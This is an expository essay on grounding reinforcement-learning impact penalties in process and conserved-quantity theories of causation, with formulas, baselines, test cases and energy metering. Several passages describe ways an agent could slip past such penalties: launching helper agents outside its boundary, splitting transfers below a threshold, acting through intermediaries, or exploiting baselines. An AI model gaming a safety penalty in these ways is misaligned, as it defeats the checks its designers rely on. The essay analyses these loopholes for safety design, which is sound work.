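# Process and conserved-quantity causation as an impact penalty for reinforcement-learning agents

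## What process theories of causation say, and what a penalty on an agent needs

An impact penalty reduces a learning agent's reward for the changes the agent makes to its surroundings. A reinforcement-learning agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The reward normally covers only the task, so a robot that earns points for crossing a room quickly loses none for breaking what stands in its way. To penalise the breakage, a designer has to decide which changes the agent caused. Process theories of causation, which philosophers of science worked out mostly between the 1970s and the end of the 1990s, give one answer. On these theories, a cause is whatever a physical process links to its effect, as a flying ball links the batter to the broken window.

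A robot swings its arm and smashes a vase. The shelf above has already come loose, and one second later it lands where the vase stood. If the robot had kept still, the shelf would have smashed the vase. Whether the vase ends up broken therefore does not depend on what the robot does, even though it was the robot that broke it.

### Dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall argued that the word "cause" covers two different relations, dependence and production, and that in cases of this sort one holds without the other. An effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. Production is harder to define, so Hall introduces it through ordinary verbs: one event produces another when it helps to generate it or bring it about. In the terms of process theories, a cause produces an effect when a continuous process runs from the cause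 to the effect and brings it about.

In Hall's own example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate, so the bottle would have shattered without hers. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it. Billy's rock and the loose shelf are both preempted backups, meaning that each would have brought about the same effect if the actual cause had not done so first.

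Hall gives two reasons why looking at timing doesn't solve the problem, even though the vase broke one second earlier because of the robot. First, things that are plainly not the cause, such as a gust of wind that nudges Suzy's rock, also change when and how an effect happens. Second, a backup can be perfect. In an example Hall credits to Steve Yablo, Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and an engine, which would have shattered the bottle in exactly the same way at the same moment if Suzy's rock had strayed at all. Suzy's throw causes the shattering even though nothing about the shattering depends on it.

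On Hall's view, production obeys three principles that dependence violates. It is transitive, meaning that the causes of a cause are also causes of its effect. It is local, meaning that a continuous sequence of intermediate events in space and time connects cause to effect. And it is intrinsic, meaning that only the laws of nature and the events in the chain linking one event to another determine whether the first produced the second. Intrinsicness matters most for a penalty. The loose shelf was not part of the chain between the arm and the vase, so it cannot affect whether the arm counts as having broken the vase. Hall offers this grouping of principles as a working hypothesis and admits that ordinary causal talk may be messier.

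Production and dependence usually coincide, as Hall stresses, so a measure of one will mostly agree with a measure of the other. But an effect can also depend on something that no process connects to it. A measure of production alone misses harms of this kind, so they need separate treatment.

### From marks to conserved quantities

Wesley Salmon set out the first of the modern process theories in his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*. He treated processes, not events, as basic. Anton Froeyman's *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* quotes a passage in which a baseball's collision with a window is an event and its flight from the bat to the window is a process. Anything that keeps a consistent structure over time is a process, but some processes, called pseudo-processes, carry no causal influence. Shadows are one example, and the spot that a turning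 searchlight throws on a wall is another. The spot moves in an orderly way, and can move faster than light if the lamp is bright enough and the wall is far enough away, but the spot at one place does not cause the spot at the next.

Salmon separated the two using marks, which are local changes to a process that persist along it without being made again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* reproduces his principle in full. It concerns a process that would keep some characteristic Q if nothing interacted with it, but in which a single local interaction at point A changes Q to Q*. The process transmits this mark to a later point B if it shows Q* at B and at every stage between, with no further interaction to maintain it. A causal process is one that can transmit a mark. A scratch made on a moving car travels with the car, whereas a spot of light moving across a wall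 turns red only while it passes a red filter held there. In this version, a causal interaction is a crossing of two processes after which both carry a lasting change.

That definition uses the words "would" and "can", so it still relies on "what if" questions. Phyllis Illari (2011), in *Why Theories of Causality Need Production*, recounts that Salmon eventually gave the theory up because it defined a causal process by what would happen if someone marked it, not by anything the process actually did. Froeyman concludes that the mark theory is really a counterfactual theory. The theory also misclassified some cases. A sound wave fails the definition because it exists only through constant interaction with the air, so it never has the undisturbed stretch required. The shadow of the Sydney Opera House counts as causal because at some moment of the day it stops lying closer to the Harbour Bridge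 than to the Opera House, and it keeps that change, which qualifies as a mark. Froeyman adds that, for Salmon, a process was causal because it transmitted its own structure. The ability to carry a mark was how an observer could tell, so the mark was a measurable proxy for production.

Five years before Salmon's book, David Fair (1979), in *Causation and the flow of energy*, proposed to identify causation with the transfer of energy or momentum, which physicists already measure. To apply Fair's definition, one first redescribes the cause and the effect as objects that have energy or momentum. The cause produces the effect if and only if at least part of that energy or momentum passes from the first set of objects to the second. The transfer is a rate of flow across the surface that separates them. In the vase case, the arm transfers kinetic energy to the glass, while the shelf, still in the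 air, has transferred none. Fair called this a programme and did not claim to have finished it. He left it to a future unified science to explain how energy transfer makes it true that, in his example, John's anger caused him to hit Bill.

It is unclear what "the same energy" means once energy has been transferred from one object to another. Following an argument by the philosopher Phil Dowe, Billy Wheeler (2018) illustrates the difficulty in *How to Find Productive Causes in Big Data* with two people pushing a car uphill. Each adds a measurable amount to the car's momentum, but nobody can identify the portion that came from one of them. This is a real problem for a theory that relies on the identity of the transferred quantity, but a smaller one for a penalty, which needs only the amounts.

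Dowe's own theory, first published in 1992, drops the requirement of identity and has two clauses:

- **Process:** a causal process is the world line of any object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- **Interaction:** a causal interaction is a meeting of world lines at which such a quantity is exchanged.

A world line is the path of an object through space and time. A conserved quantity is one whose total does not change in a closed system. Dowe relies on current physics for the list, which includes mass-energy, linear momentum and electric charge. Daniel Hausman (2002) explains the remaining terms in *Physical causation*, a review of Dowe's book. To possess a quantity is to have some amount of it, which may be zero. An uncharged glass rod possesses charge, whereas a beam of light does not possess even a zero amount. An exchange is a change in the amount that one process has, matched by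 changes in the others. Shadows do not count as causal processes under these definitions because they have shape, position and speed, but no energy or momentum. We can exclude them without asking what would happen if someone marked them.

Salmon accepted most of this and added a condition. In his 1997 version, a causal process must *transmit* a conserved quantity, meaning that it has a fixed, nonzero amount of the quantity at every stage from A to B, and no interaction along the way exchanges that quantity. The condition was again meant to rule out the spot of light, which crosses patches of wall that are all warm. Salmon excludes the spot because only an endless series of new interactions keeps energy along its path. Dowe excludes it because the energy belongs to the patches of wall, not to the spot.

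Dowe's theory suits a meter on a robot better than Salmon's. According to *Causal Processes in C*-Algebraic Setting* (2020), Dowe lets the amount of a conserved quantity vary along a process, lets it be zero, and even allows an object whose existence has gaps. Salmon's condition is stricter, perhaps too strict for an ordinary room. A ball rolling over carpet loses energy to the carpet at every point, so, read literally, Salmon's condition leaves no interval in which the ball transmits energy. A meter on a robot has to tolerate such losses. Froeyman objects that Dowe's theory repeats Fair's and adds nothing about what causation is, but that would matter little to an engineer.

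### Information, and an unbroken series of steps

Energy and momentum are natural quantities to track when an arm hits a vase, but they fit less well when a program deletes a file. Philosophers had already worried about the same problem. Illari observes that the sciences of cancer do not deal with charge, mass or momentum, although "smoking causes cancer" is as legitimate a causal claim as any other. She turns to John Collier, who proposed in 1999 that "causation is the transfer of a particular token of a quantity of information" between states of a system.

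Collier defines the information in a thing without reference to anyone's mind. One asks a standard series of yes-or-no questions that single the thing out from everything else, writes the answers as a string of ones and zeros, and compresses the string as far as possible. The compressed string measures the information. A process in a system is causal from one time to a later one if and only if some particular part of the information in its stages is identical at both times. Collier's 2010 version adds channels. For example, a torch is a channel because its switch, battery, case and bulb form a connected series, and the state of the switch constrains the state of the bulb. A *physical* causal process needs a channel that runs through every intermediate state.

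The account covers more cases, but Wheeler, who is sympathetic to it, calls it "too abstract to be of practical use by scientists in its current form" because it gives no way to recognise that the same token has arrived. He proposes comparing amounts instead of tracking tokens, much as Dowe does with momentum. This requires choosing among several mathematical measures of information, which give different results.

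The intermediate states in Collier's later definition introduce a requirement that most of these theories share, which can be called mechanistic continuity. An unbroken series of steps, each next to the one before, must connect a cause to its effect. Bertrand Russell had already stated this in 1948 as a postulate of scientific inference, and Hall's principle of locality is much the same. Salmon illustrates it with a garage door, an example Illari borrows. A finger presses a button on the remote control, a radio signal crosses the driveway, the signal acts on the motor, and the door rises. Without the signal, nothing would link the button press to the door's rising, however reliably one followed the other.

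Illari argues that scientists rely on this demand for continuity all the time, mostly without mentioning it. A biochemist rules out a proposed reaction if the cell does not have enough energy to drive it, and an event cannot cause something that light from it could not yet have reached. Bare statements of dependence do not provide such constraints. Some in the tradition do not insist on continuity: Dowe allows gaps, and Collier has suggested that the requirement about intermediate states may be unnecessary. Continuity is the only idea here that needs no physical quantity. It requires only a description of the world in steps and a rule for which steps are neighbours, and a simulated environment normally supplies both.

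### Reward, penalty and baseline

In reinforcement learning, the environment is in a *state* sₜ at each time step t. The agent picks an *action* aₜ according to its *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a *reward* r(sₜ, aₜ). The triple of old state, action and new state is a *transition*. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

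An impact penalty changes the reward from r to

r − λC,

where C is the measured impact of the step and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of impact. Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the role of the weight with a vase and an omelette. (They write β for λ.) Put numbers on their example. The short way across the room, through the vase, is worth 10 points and the way round it 9. An omelette is worth 50. If breaking the vase or the eggs costs λC = 5, the robot does better to walk round the vase, 9 against 5, and it still makes the omelette, for a net 45. A flat ban on irreversible acts would have ruled out the omelette as well.

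The penalty's effect then depends on how C is defined. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) first considers the distance between the present state and the initial state. An agent penalized for that distance would resist every change, including changes made by nature or other people. The paper therefore suggests a comparison with what would have happened under a hypothetical policy of standing still, so that the agent isn't penalized for changes that would have occurred anyway. This reference course of events is the baseline, and penalties of this type usually compute C as a deviation from it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the side-effects literature in those terms.

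Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid environments. When the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. The second baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. In the environment that shows its flaw, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a continuing deviation, and the agent does best to collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt. The third, the stepwise inaction baseline, avoids this problem by using the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses this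 baseline, partly because it guarantees no penalty for inaction. To detect delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare two simulated futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent idle in both.

For the vase under the loose shelf, a simple deviation measure could be 1 at any step where the vase is whole in the baseline run and broken in the actual one, and 0 otherwise. With Krakovna and colleagues' weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ on the value k steps ahead, a permanent difference adds up to 1. Without a shelf, the penalty for the blow is therefore 1. If the shelf lands one step after the blow, the two runs differ for a single step and the penalty is 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01, a hundredth of the penalty for the same blow without the shelf. With a perfect backup like Yablo's, the penalty would be 0.

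### What a measure of production would change

Suppose instead that C is the amount of some tracked quantity that passed from the agent into its surroundings during the step. If the arm delivers two joules to the vase, C is 2 whether or not the shelf is overhead, so the presence of a backup cause doesn't reduce the penalty. This measure also doesn't require simulating a world in which the agent did nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that "doing nothing" has no clear meaning for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. A simulated future is also only as accurate as the model behind it. Under a baseline, an agent whose model wrongly predicts that the shelf will fall can break the vase with almost no penalty.

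A penalty on transfers also gives different results in the conveyor-belt examples. An agent that leaves the sushi alone transfers nothing to the dish, while one that grabs it does. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is another transfer, so it adds to the penalty instead of cancelling the earlier one. But lifting the vase off the belt is also penalized, because the amount of energy transferred doesn't distinguish saving the vase from breaking it. Footsteps and warm air are penalized too, unless the designer decides which transfers count.

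Standing still incurs the lowest penalty under such a measure, so the task reward has to outweigh the penalty. *RLVP* (2026) penalises what an agent does on the way to its goal and rewards the outcome separately. It reports that with the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every training run.

Hall thought that production was the wrong relation to consult when deciding what to do, because what matters for choice is how the outcome depends on the action. Suppose you care only that your team wins, and it will certainly win if you sit out and probably lose if you play. You should sit out, even though you could help to *produce* a victory only by playing. Hall allows one exception, which is that a person may care about who produced what. If something awful is going to happen regardless, it may still matter a good deal whether it happens through your own conduct. A production-based penalty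 writes that concern into the reward. It suits designers who don't want the agent to break a vase, even one that would break anyway. Designers who care only how many vases survive have less use for it, except as a safeguard in case the model used to predict what will happen to the vases is wrong.

None of the philosophers built their theories for this purpose. Salmon and Dowe described their work as "empirical analysis", an account of what causation is in the actual world, supported by physics rather than by how people use the word. Hausman compares Dowe's clauses, read this way, to the statement that energy is conserved. He still doubts that they succeed, because no branch of science has a technical notion of causation for them to describe. He also notes that a link through processes is symmetrical, since the same chain joins the arm to the vase and the vase to the arm. A penalty can add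 a direction by counting only what passes outward from the agent, but the theories do not provide a list of things to measure in a given environment.

Machine-learning papers that draw on these theories handle that gap differently. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) starts from Salmon and Dowe and treats events as changes in state or action variables, which any reinforcement-learning environment records. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) considers conserved quantities as a way to trace causes inside neural networks. It finds a candidate in designs that carry a state vector from one time step to the next, such as LSTMs and state space models. It leaves open what the conserved quantity might be in the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

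## What has to be decided before anything is measured

Dowe's two clauses define a causal process and a causal interaction, but they aren't enough to measure an agent's impact. They leave open where a robot ends and its surroundings begin, and which of the many exchanges around a moving arm should be penalized. A designer has to decide five things: where the agent's boundary lies, which quantity to track, which transfers count, how far downstream to follow them, and how to add them up.

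### The general form of the penalty

All five choices appear in one formula for the measured impact of a step:

C = Σ wᵢ|Δqᵢ|

The sum runs over the counted transfers, numbered by i. The agent boundary fixes where counting begins. Δqᵢ is the amount of the tracked quantity q that transfer i moves, and the weight wᵢ sets how much a unit of that transfer matters. The resulting sum, C, enters the reward as r − λC.

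Suppose that in one step an arm gives 2 joules to a vase, 0.5 to the table and 0.1 to the air. With every weight at 1, C is 2.6. With a weight of 10 for the vase, 1 for the table and 0 for the air, C is 20.5. Multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves the penalty unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter. The weights also convert units, because joules of energy and kilogram metres per second of momentum can't be added directly.

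The absolute-value bars around Δqᵢ stop opposite transfers from cancelling. An agent that throws a ball with 2 joules and then catches it, taking the 2 joules back, scores 4 with the bars and 0 without them. A designer could instead count only what leaves the agent, but then an agent that chills a fish tank incurs no penalty, since the heat moves towards the agent. Designers of baseline methods face the same choice. Naiff and Goel (2023) show in *Low-impact agency* that two well-known measures are both weighted sums of differences between the actual state and a baseline state. Attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, takes absolute values. Relative reachability, which compares how easily the agent could reach other states, counts only losses.

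### Where the agent ends

If the boundary between agent and environment lies at the motor, the arm belongs to the environment, and the agent is penalized even for waving it in empty air. If the boundary lies at the surface of the arm, the penalty for a wave covers only the small amount of energy that the air absorbs. A hammer in the gripper can count as part of either the agent or the environment. Physics doesn't determine where the boundary should go. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, leaves the level of analysis to the purpose at hand. One investigator treats a gas molecule's flight between two collisions as a single process, while another treats a baseball's whole flight from bat to window as one, despite innumerable collisions with the air.

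Where the boundary is drawn matters less than keeping it fixed during measurement. Suppose a robot picks up a battery holding 100,000 joules, and its software redraws the boundary to include whatever the robot is carrying. The energy inside the boundary rises by 100,000 joules, although almost none has passed from one object to another. It falls by the same amount when the robot puts the battery down, so carrying the battery across a room results in a penalty of 200,000 joules.

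Sungho Choi's counterexample to Salmon's theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. A shadow crosses a metal plate from one side to the other, which has twice as much charge per unit of area. If the "object" is whatever piece of plate the shadow covers at each moment, its charge doubles at the dividing line. This counts as an interaction under Salmon's definition, even though no charge has moved. Dowe excludes such objects by requiring an object to remain the same thing over time. A designer can keep the boundary fixed, or subtract any change in the conserved quantity that comes only from redrawing it.

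For a software agent, the boundary might lie at an API call, a request that one program sends to another. A meter there would record a few dozen bytes whether the request reads a database or wipes it. A meter inside the database would record the difference, but the designer may not have access to the database.

Naiff and Goel summarise an argument that an agent can get round some impact measures by building a second agent. A penalty on increases in what the agent itself can do doesn't cover the power of a helper it doesn't control. Drawing the boundary around a single program leaves a similar gap, because the penalty then covers the command that launches the helper but not the helper's later work. Extending the boundary to every program the agent starts closes this gap, provided that the designer can keep track of them all.

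### Which quantity to track

In *Causation as Folk Science*, Norton (2003) considers the process view the most promising account of causation, but he sees problems with any way of choosing the list of conserved quantities. A short list, such as energy and momentum, may fail as physics develops. Some Newtonian systems already violate the conservation of both, and general relativity often does not define the energy of an extended system. With a generous list, "we risk trivialization by the construction of artificial conserved quantities", because someone can tailor a quantity to make any process count as causal.

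The first danger is unlikely to arise for a household robot, but the second is a real risk for anyone who invents a quantity for a simulated world. Suppose a designer defines a quantity called "shade", of which exactly one unit exists. The shadow of the robot's arm carries the unit, which passes to any object that cracks while the shadow lies on it. Now a vase cracks from heat just as the shadow crosses it. The world lines of the shadow and the vase have met, and the unit has passed from one to the other without changing the total amount of shade. By Dowe's clauses, the shadow has causally interacted with the vase.

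The objection that shade isn't really conserved depends on a definition of conservation, and philosophers have struggled to give one that doesn't assume causation. The usual definition relies on closed systems, but Hitchcock (1995) objected in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* that a closed system is simply one with no causal interactions with anything outside it. If so, the theory defines causal interactions by conserved quantities, conserved quantities by closed systems, and closed systems by causal interactions.

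Dowe proposed that a system is closed when there is no net flow of the quantity into or out of it. Choi (2003), in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Closed Systems*, replies that this leaves a "blatant circularity". Physicists speak of a flow of energy or charge but never of a flow of speed, because the idea of flow already assumes that the thing flowing is conserved. Choi's own definition uses only rates of change. Write Q_in for the amount of a quantity inside a system and Q_out for the amount in the rest of the world. The system fails to be closed at a given moment exactly when

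dQ_in/dt = −dQ_out/dt ≠ 0,

and otherwise it is closed. A quantity is then conserved if every change inside a system goes with an equal and opposite change outside. Energy passes this test: when friction slows a sliding block, the molecules of the surface gain exactly what the block loses. Velocity fails it. If two particles of different mass attract each other, the lighter one speeds up more than the heavier one slows or speeds up in return.

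In *The Conserved Quantity Theory Defended* (2000), Dowe argued that the charge of circularity does not apply because the theory is an empirical analysis, not a conceptual one. Hitchcock maintained in *Problems for the Conserved Quantity Theory* (2009) that the theory cannot both avoid circularity and give conserved quantities a substantive role.

A designer can accept a circular definition and still use Choi's equation as an audit. If the agent's losses don't match the world's gains, the meter has missed a channel. But the audit doesn't remove Norton's worry, because shade, whose total is always one, passes it. To rule out shade, the designer should also compute the amount in an object from that object's present state, without mentioning the harm whose cause is in question.

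Choi also stresses that a system is closed only with respect to a particular quantity. A box can be isolated with respect to charge while light passes in and out, because photons carry no charge. A penalty that tracked only charge would therefore put no limit on an agent's use of a laser. Tracking energy and momentum leaves gaps too. Lupher (2009) argues in *A physical critique of physical causation* that the conserved quantity theory doesn't account for static interactions. A robot can trap people in a room by leaning on the door, although the motionless door gains no energy or momentum.

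### Which transfers count

Almost every action an agent takes transfers something to almost everything else. Moving an arm slightly changes its gravitational pull on other bodies. That change spreads at the speed of light and eventually reaches everything in the arm's future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal from the arm could reach. Naiff and Goel describe a closely related "fundamental problem" for impact measures, which is that every action rearranges atoms, which rearrange further atoms at the next step. Handfield, Twardy and colleagues, in *The metaphysics of causal models*, complain that a naive process theory "massively overgenerates causes". In the story where Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, light travels from Billy's throw to the bottle, so a physical process links the two even though Billy's rock never hits it.

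A penalty that counts each object as either affected or unaffected will therefore saturate. If every available action affects the same N objects, each one earns r − λN, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest reward r. Raising λ doesn't help, because it lowers every score equally. The failure may also appear late. An agent with a crude model of the world sees few links between its actions and distant objects, and it behaves carefully during training. With a better model it finds links everywhere, and the penalty stops affecting its choices even though the formula hasn't changed.

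One repair is to count only transfers above a threshold. Dowe (2004) allows for something similar in *Causation and Misconnections*. He considers a photographer whose flash illuminates two billiard balls as they collide. If the light changes the balls' momentum at all, it is one of the causes of the black ball's sinking, since on his theory "all contributions count as causes, however small". People then have practical reasons to ignore the negligible ones. But if the threshold is 1 joule per step, an agent that knows this can deliver 10 joules in twelve steps of less than 0.9 joules each and avoid the penalty. Adding up transfers over time would catch this, but it would also penalize a long walk across the room.

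A fixed threshold also misses triggers, which are small transfers that release a much larger store of energy or activity, such as pressing a switch. A threshold relative to the energy an object already has does a little better in some cases. Choi notes that scientists treat a heavy falling body as approximately closed because it exchanges little energy with the air compared with the energy it has, but they don't treat a feather this way. By that standard, a joule that counts for a feather would not count for a boulder. A relative threshold also lets an agent add a lot of heat to a lake before the transfer counts.

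Another repair keeps every effect but measures its size, for instance by summing how far everything has moved from where it would otherwise have been. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument against this. An AI's actions push the Earth very slightly to one side, which noticeably shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human being would add very little to the total by comparison. Weather causes a similar problem on a shorter timescale, because if any movement eventually rearranges the atmosphere, a deliberate storm also adds little.

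The sum is easier to bound when it covers transfers of a conserved quantity at the agent's boundary. An agent can't transfer more energy than it has or draws in, so a finger twitch incurs only a small penalty, even if it affects the weather a year later. This is probably the best argument for tracking a conserved quantity. But the same limit makes the measure miss the effects of triggers, because the energy released by a switch doesn't come from the agent.

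Counting only foreseeable effects excludes the storm that nobody could have predicted. Naiff and Goel favour some version of this. Lifting a finger now might, through the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born, and they don't want an agent to weigh that. But the rule also misses harm with unknown victims. An agent that releases a poison may be unable to predict who will drink it. Using expected totals partly fixes this. If each of 1,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of being poisoned, the forecast is one victim, even though no particular person is likely to be poisoned. However, the forecast needs a model of the world, so, as with baselines, a bad model can make the penalty for harm too small.

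Handfield and colleagues turn to salience, which would be another source for the weights in the formula. A baseball flying towards a window stands out as a possible cause of the breakage, while a photon on the same path doesn't. They admit that salience is partly psychological and may depend on what people already believe about causes. A designer who uses it relies on people for some of the causal judgments that the meter was supposed to supply.

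### Processes that link without explaining

Someone chalks the white ball before a shot, and the white ball then knocks the black ball into a pocket. Chalking is an interaction, and a process runs from it to the black ball, but the chalk isn't why the ball sank. The example comes from the philosopher James Woodward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his diagnosis that what makes a process causal "tells us nothing about which features of the process" matter to the outcome. Hitchcock had raised the same general problem in 1995. Salmon accepted his criticism and compared the network of processes to a map of telephone lines that gives no information about the messages.

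Dowe (1999), in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Chance Raising*, replied by narrowing what counts as a causal link. He requires a thread of facts from cause to effect, each about an object having some amount of a conserved quantity. The thread may pass from one object to another, or from one quantity to another, only at an interaction in which those quantities change together under a single law. Suppose a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge and later hits a second ball. The definition handles this case well: the charge and the momentum never change together, so the charging doesn't count as a cause of the collision.

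The chalk case is harder because someone must first translate "chalking the ball" into a statement about conserved quantities. Chalk has mass, so one reasonable translation might produce a thread after all.

Dowe conceded that threads don't fully solve the problem, and gave a numerical example. An object has 50 units of some quantity and dies if the quantity falls below 45. One event adds 20 units, a second removes 30, and the object ends with 40. A single thread runs from the first event to the death, because the same object and quantity are involved throughout, yet the first event made the death less likely. Similarly, if John turns on a heater and Jane opens a window, the room may end up colder than before.

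By 2004 Dowe had come to accept the awkward result that the heater helped cause the room's actual temperature, 4 °C in his example, and that "colder than before" is too loose a description to be an effect in his theory. That may be a good answer for a theory of causation, but it doesn't help with a penalty, because the sum adds 20 units for the event that helped and 30 for the one that killed, as if they differed only in degree. The camera flash, by contrast, causes no problem for a sum of magnitudes, since its contribution to C is as tiny as its contribution to the collision.

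Salmon's response to Hitchcock was to require two things of a causal explanation, a connecting process and statistical relevance. The second means that the outcome has a different probability with the cause than without it, other conditions being equal:

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not C),

where B is the outcome, A the background conditions and C, in this formula only, the supposed cause. Applied to the penalty, the weight of a transfer would be zero if it left the probability of harm unchanged. The chalk would drop out, and a designer who counted only increases could exempt the heater too.

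But this brings back dependence and its problem with backup causes. Salmon describes a baseball heading for a window that a stray bullet shatters first. If A includes the ball on its way, the window breaks with or without the bullet, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the bullet gets a weight of zero. A designer can avoid this by asking about kinds of event, such as how often windows break when bullets hit them compared with when only air does. The approaching ball then makes no difference to the bullet's weight. Salmon relies on observed frequencies of that sort when he dismisses air molecules and the players' shouts as causes of a broken window. But someone has to collect the frequencies and decide which outcomes are harms.

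### How far to follow, and how to add up

Causal processes continue past the first object an agent affects. Dowe describes a mother who sends her son to buy milk, and in the shop he steals some chocolate. If causation is transitive, she caused the theft. Dowe suggests that people usually leave out such long chains because they have less control over them, and legal responsibility usually ends before the chain gets too long. An impact penalty needs an explicit rule for how far to follow the chain. Naiff and Goel point out that a time window that is too short misses delayed effects.

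Following transfers downstream can also count the same energy more than once. Suppose an arm gives 2 joules to the first ball in a line of ten, and each ball passes all of it to the next. Counting only the transfer at the agent's boundary gives 2 joules. Counting all ten transfers gives 20, although no energy has been added. Halving the weight at each transfer keeps the total below 4 however long the line is. But then breaking a vase at the far end adds almost nothing to the penalty, because the transfer to the tenth ball counts as only 2/512 of a joule, about 0.004. An agent trained with this rule therefore has a reason to act through intermediaries.

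The method of adding up transfers also affects the agent's incentives. A plain sum treats ten nudges of 1 joule the same as one blow of 10 joules. Squaring each transfer first gives 10 for the nudges and 100 for the blow, so the agent can lower its penalty by spreading its impact over many small transfers. Some proposals count only the largest change. Naiff and Goel describe one that would estimate billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they suggest penalising the largest expected deviation. Under such a rule, an agent that has struck one blow of 10 joules can strike any number of smaller ones without increasing its penalty.

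A total in joules does not measure importance, whichever rule is used to add up the transfers. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues that something must be physically different for an event to have an impact, but that not every physical difference matters. One of its examples of an event that matters a great deal but changes few objects is being locked in a room, which takes only the turn of a key. Naiff and Goel conclude that measuring impact requires some specification of what people care about. In the formula, the weights provide that specification, including any zero weights for transfers that the task itself requires. A penalty on transfers is therefore less neutral than its physical units suggest, although choosing a few coarse weights, for people, other people's property and everything else, takes much less work than specifying human values in full.

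### Four test cases

Four cases distinguish the proxies better than a long list of puzzles would. The same vase breaks in each physical version, and the same file is lost in each software version.

| Case | Physical version | Software version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct push | The arm knocks the vase off a table, giving it 2 joules. | The agent deletes the file. |
| Trigger | The arm presses a latch with 0.01 joules. A 5 kg weight falls one metre onto the vase, releasing about 49 joules. | The agent sends a one-line command that starts someone else's deletion script. |
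| Removed safeguard | The arm takes away a foam mat. Later a cat knocks the vase onto the bare floor. | The agent stops the copying of files to a second disk. Later the first disk fails. |
| Preempted backup | The arm smashes the vase one second before a loose shelf would have done so. | The agent deletes the file one minute before a scheduled clean-up would have done so. |

The removed safeguard is a case of double prevention, which means bringing about an effect by removing what would have prevented it. Handfield and colleagues discuss a wartime example from Hall, in which a fighter shoots down an enemy plane that would have destroyed a bomber, and the bomber then hits its target. Bullets fly from the fighter to the enemy and a bomb falls from the bomber to the target, but no process connects the fighter to the target. Similarly, nothing passes from the arm to the vase when the arm moves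 the mat.

A designer who wants the vase to stay intact would want a substantial penalty in all four cases. The loss is the same each time, so any difference in score comes from how the agent brought it about. An ordinary footstep should score far below all four, because a saturated measure would also give the four cases equal scores.

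## Metering the energy and momentum an agent passes on

Energy and momentum are the easiest quantities to track, because a robot's software, or a simulation of the robot, already works with the forces and velocities that determine them. When a gripper pushes an object, the power it delivers is force times velocity,

P = F · v,

where F is the force on the object and v is the velocity of the point on the object where the force acts. A push of 20 newtons (N) on a crate sliding at 0.5 m/s delivers 10 watts, or 10 joules every second. Adding up the power over time gives the energy E that passes through the contact, and adding up the force alone gives the momentum p:

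E = ∫ F · v dt and p = ∫ F dt.

### Booking the work to the object touched

At every time step, a physics simulator can list which bodies are touching, where, and with what force. For each contact between a body inside the agent boundary and one outside it, the meter multiplies force by velocity and by the length of the step, and adds the result to a running total for the outside body. If the contact also turns that body, as when a gripper twists a door handle, the meter adds torque times angular velocity times the length of the step. Each total then enters the formula for C with the weight the designer gave that body.

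On a real robot, the force measurements come from sensors. Many arms have a single force sensor at the wrist. It can't separate the forces from two objects that the gripper touches at once, and it doesn't detect the impact when the elbow knocks over a vase.

The formula must use the object's velocity, not the gripper's. Suppose a gripper drags across a tabletop for half a metre against 10 N of friction. It does 5 J of work, but the table doesn't move, so by the formula it receives nothing. The 5 J turns into heat where the surfaces rub, and perhaps leaves a scratch. A designer who wants scratches to count can use the sliding speed between the surfaces and attribute the frictional heat to the table.

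Metering the work also gives a different result from comparing the object's energy before and after. Pushing a crate three metres against 20 N of friction takes 60 J of work, although the crate starts and ends at rest.

Careful handling can incur a larger penalty than breakage. Lifting a 1 kg vase onto a shelf one metre higher takes 9.8 J, almost five times the 2 J that knocks it off the table in the direct-push test case. With equal weights, an agent therefore loses less reward by breaking the vase than by putting it somewhere safe. Counting only kinetic energy would remove most of the penalty for slow lifting, but the agent could then lift the vase slowly and drop it with almost no penalty, because gravity supplies the energy of the fall.

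Metering momentum covers one case that metering energy misses. The robot that traps people by leaning on a door does no work on the door, but if it leans with 50 N for ten seconds, it passes 500 kg·m/s through the door into the building, and a meter at the contact records this. The same meter records 98 kg·m/s every second for a 10 kg robot standing on the floor, so the penalty needs to give the floor a weight of zero.

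### One collision in three frames

A 10 kg robot moving at 1 m/s strikes a 2 kg box at rest. The collision is elastic, so no energy turns into heat. By conservation of energy and momentum, the robot slows to 0.67 m/s and the box moves off at 1.67 m/s. The box gains ½ × 2 × 1.67² = 2.78 J of kinetic energy and 3.33 kg·m/s of momentum, and the robot loses the same amounts.

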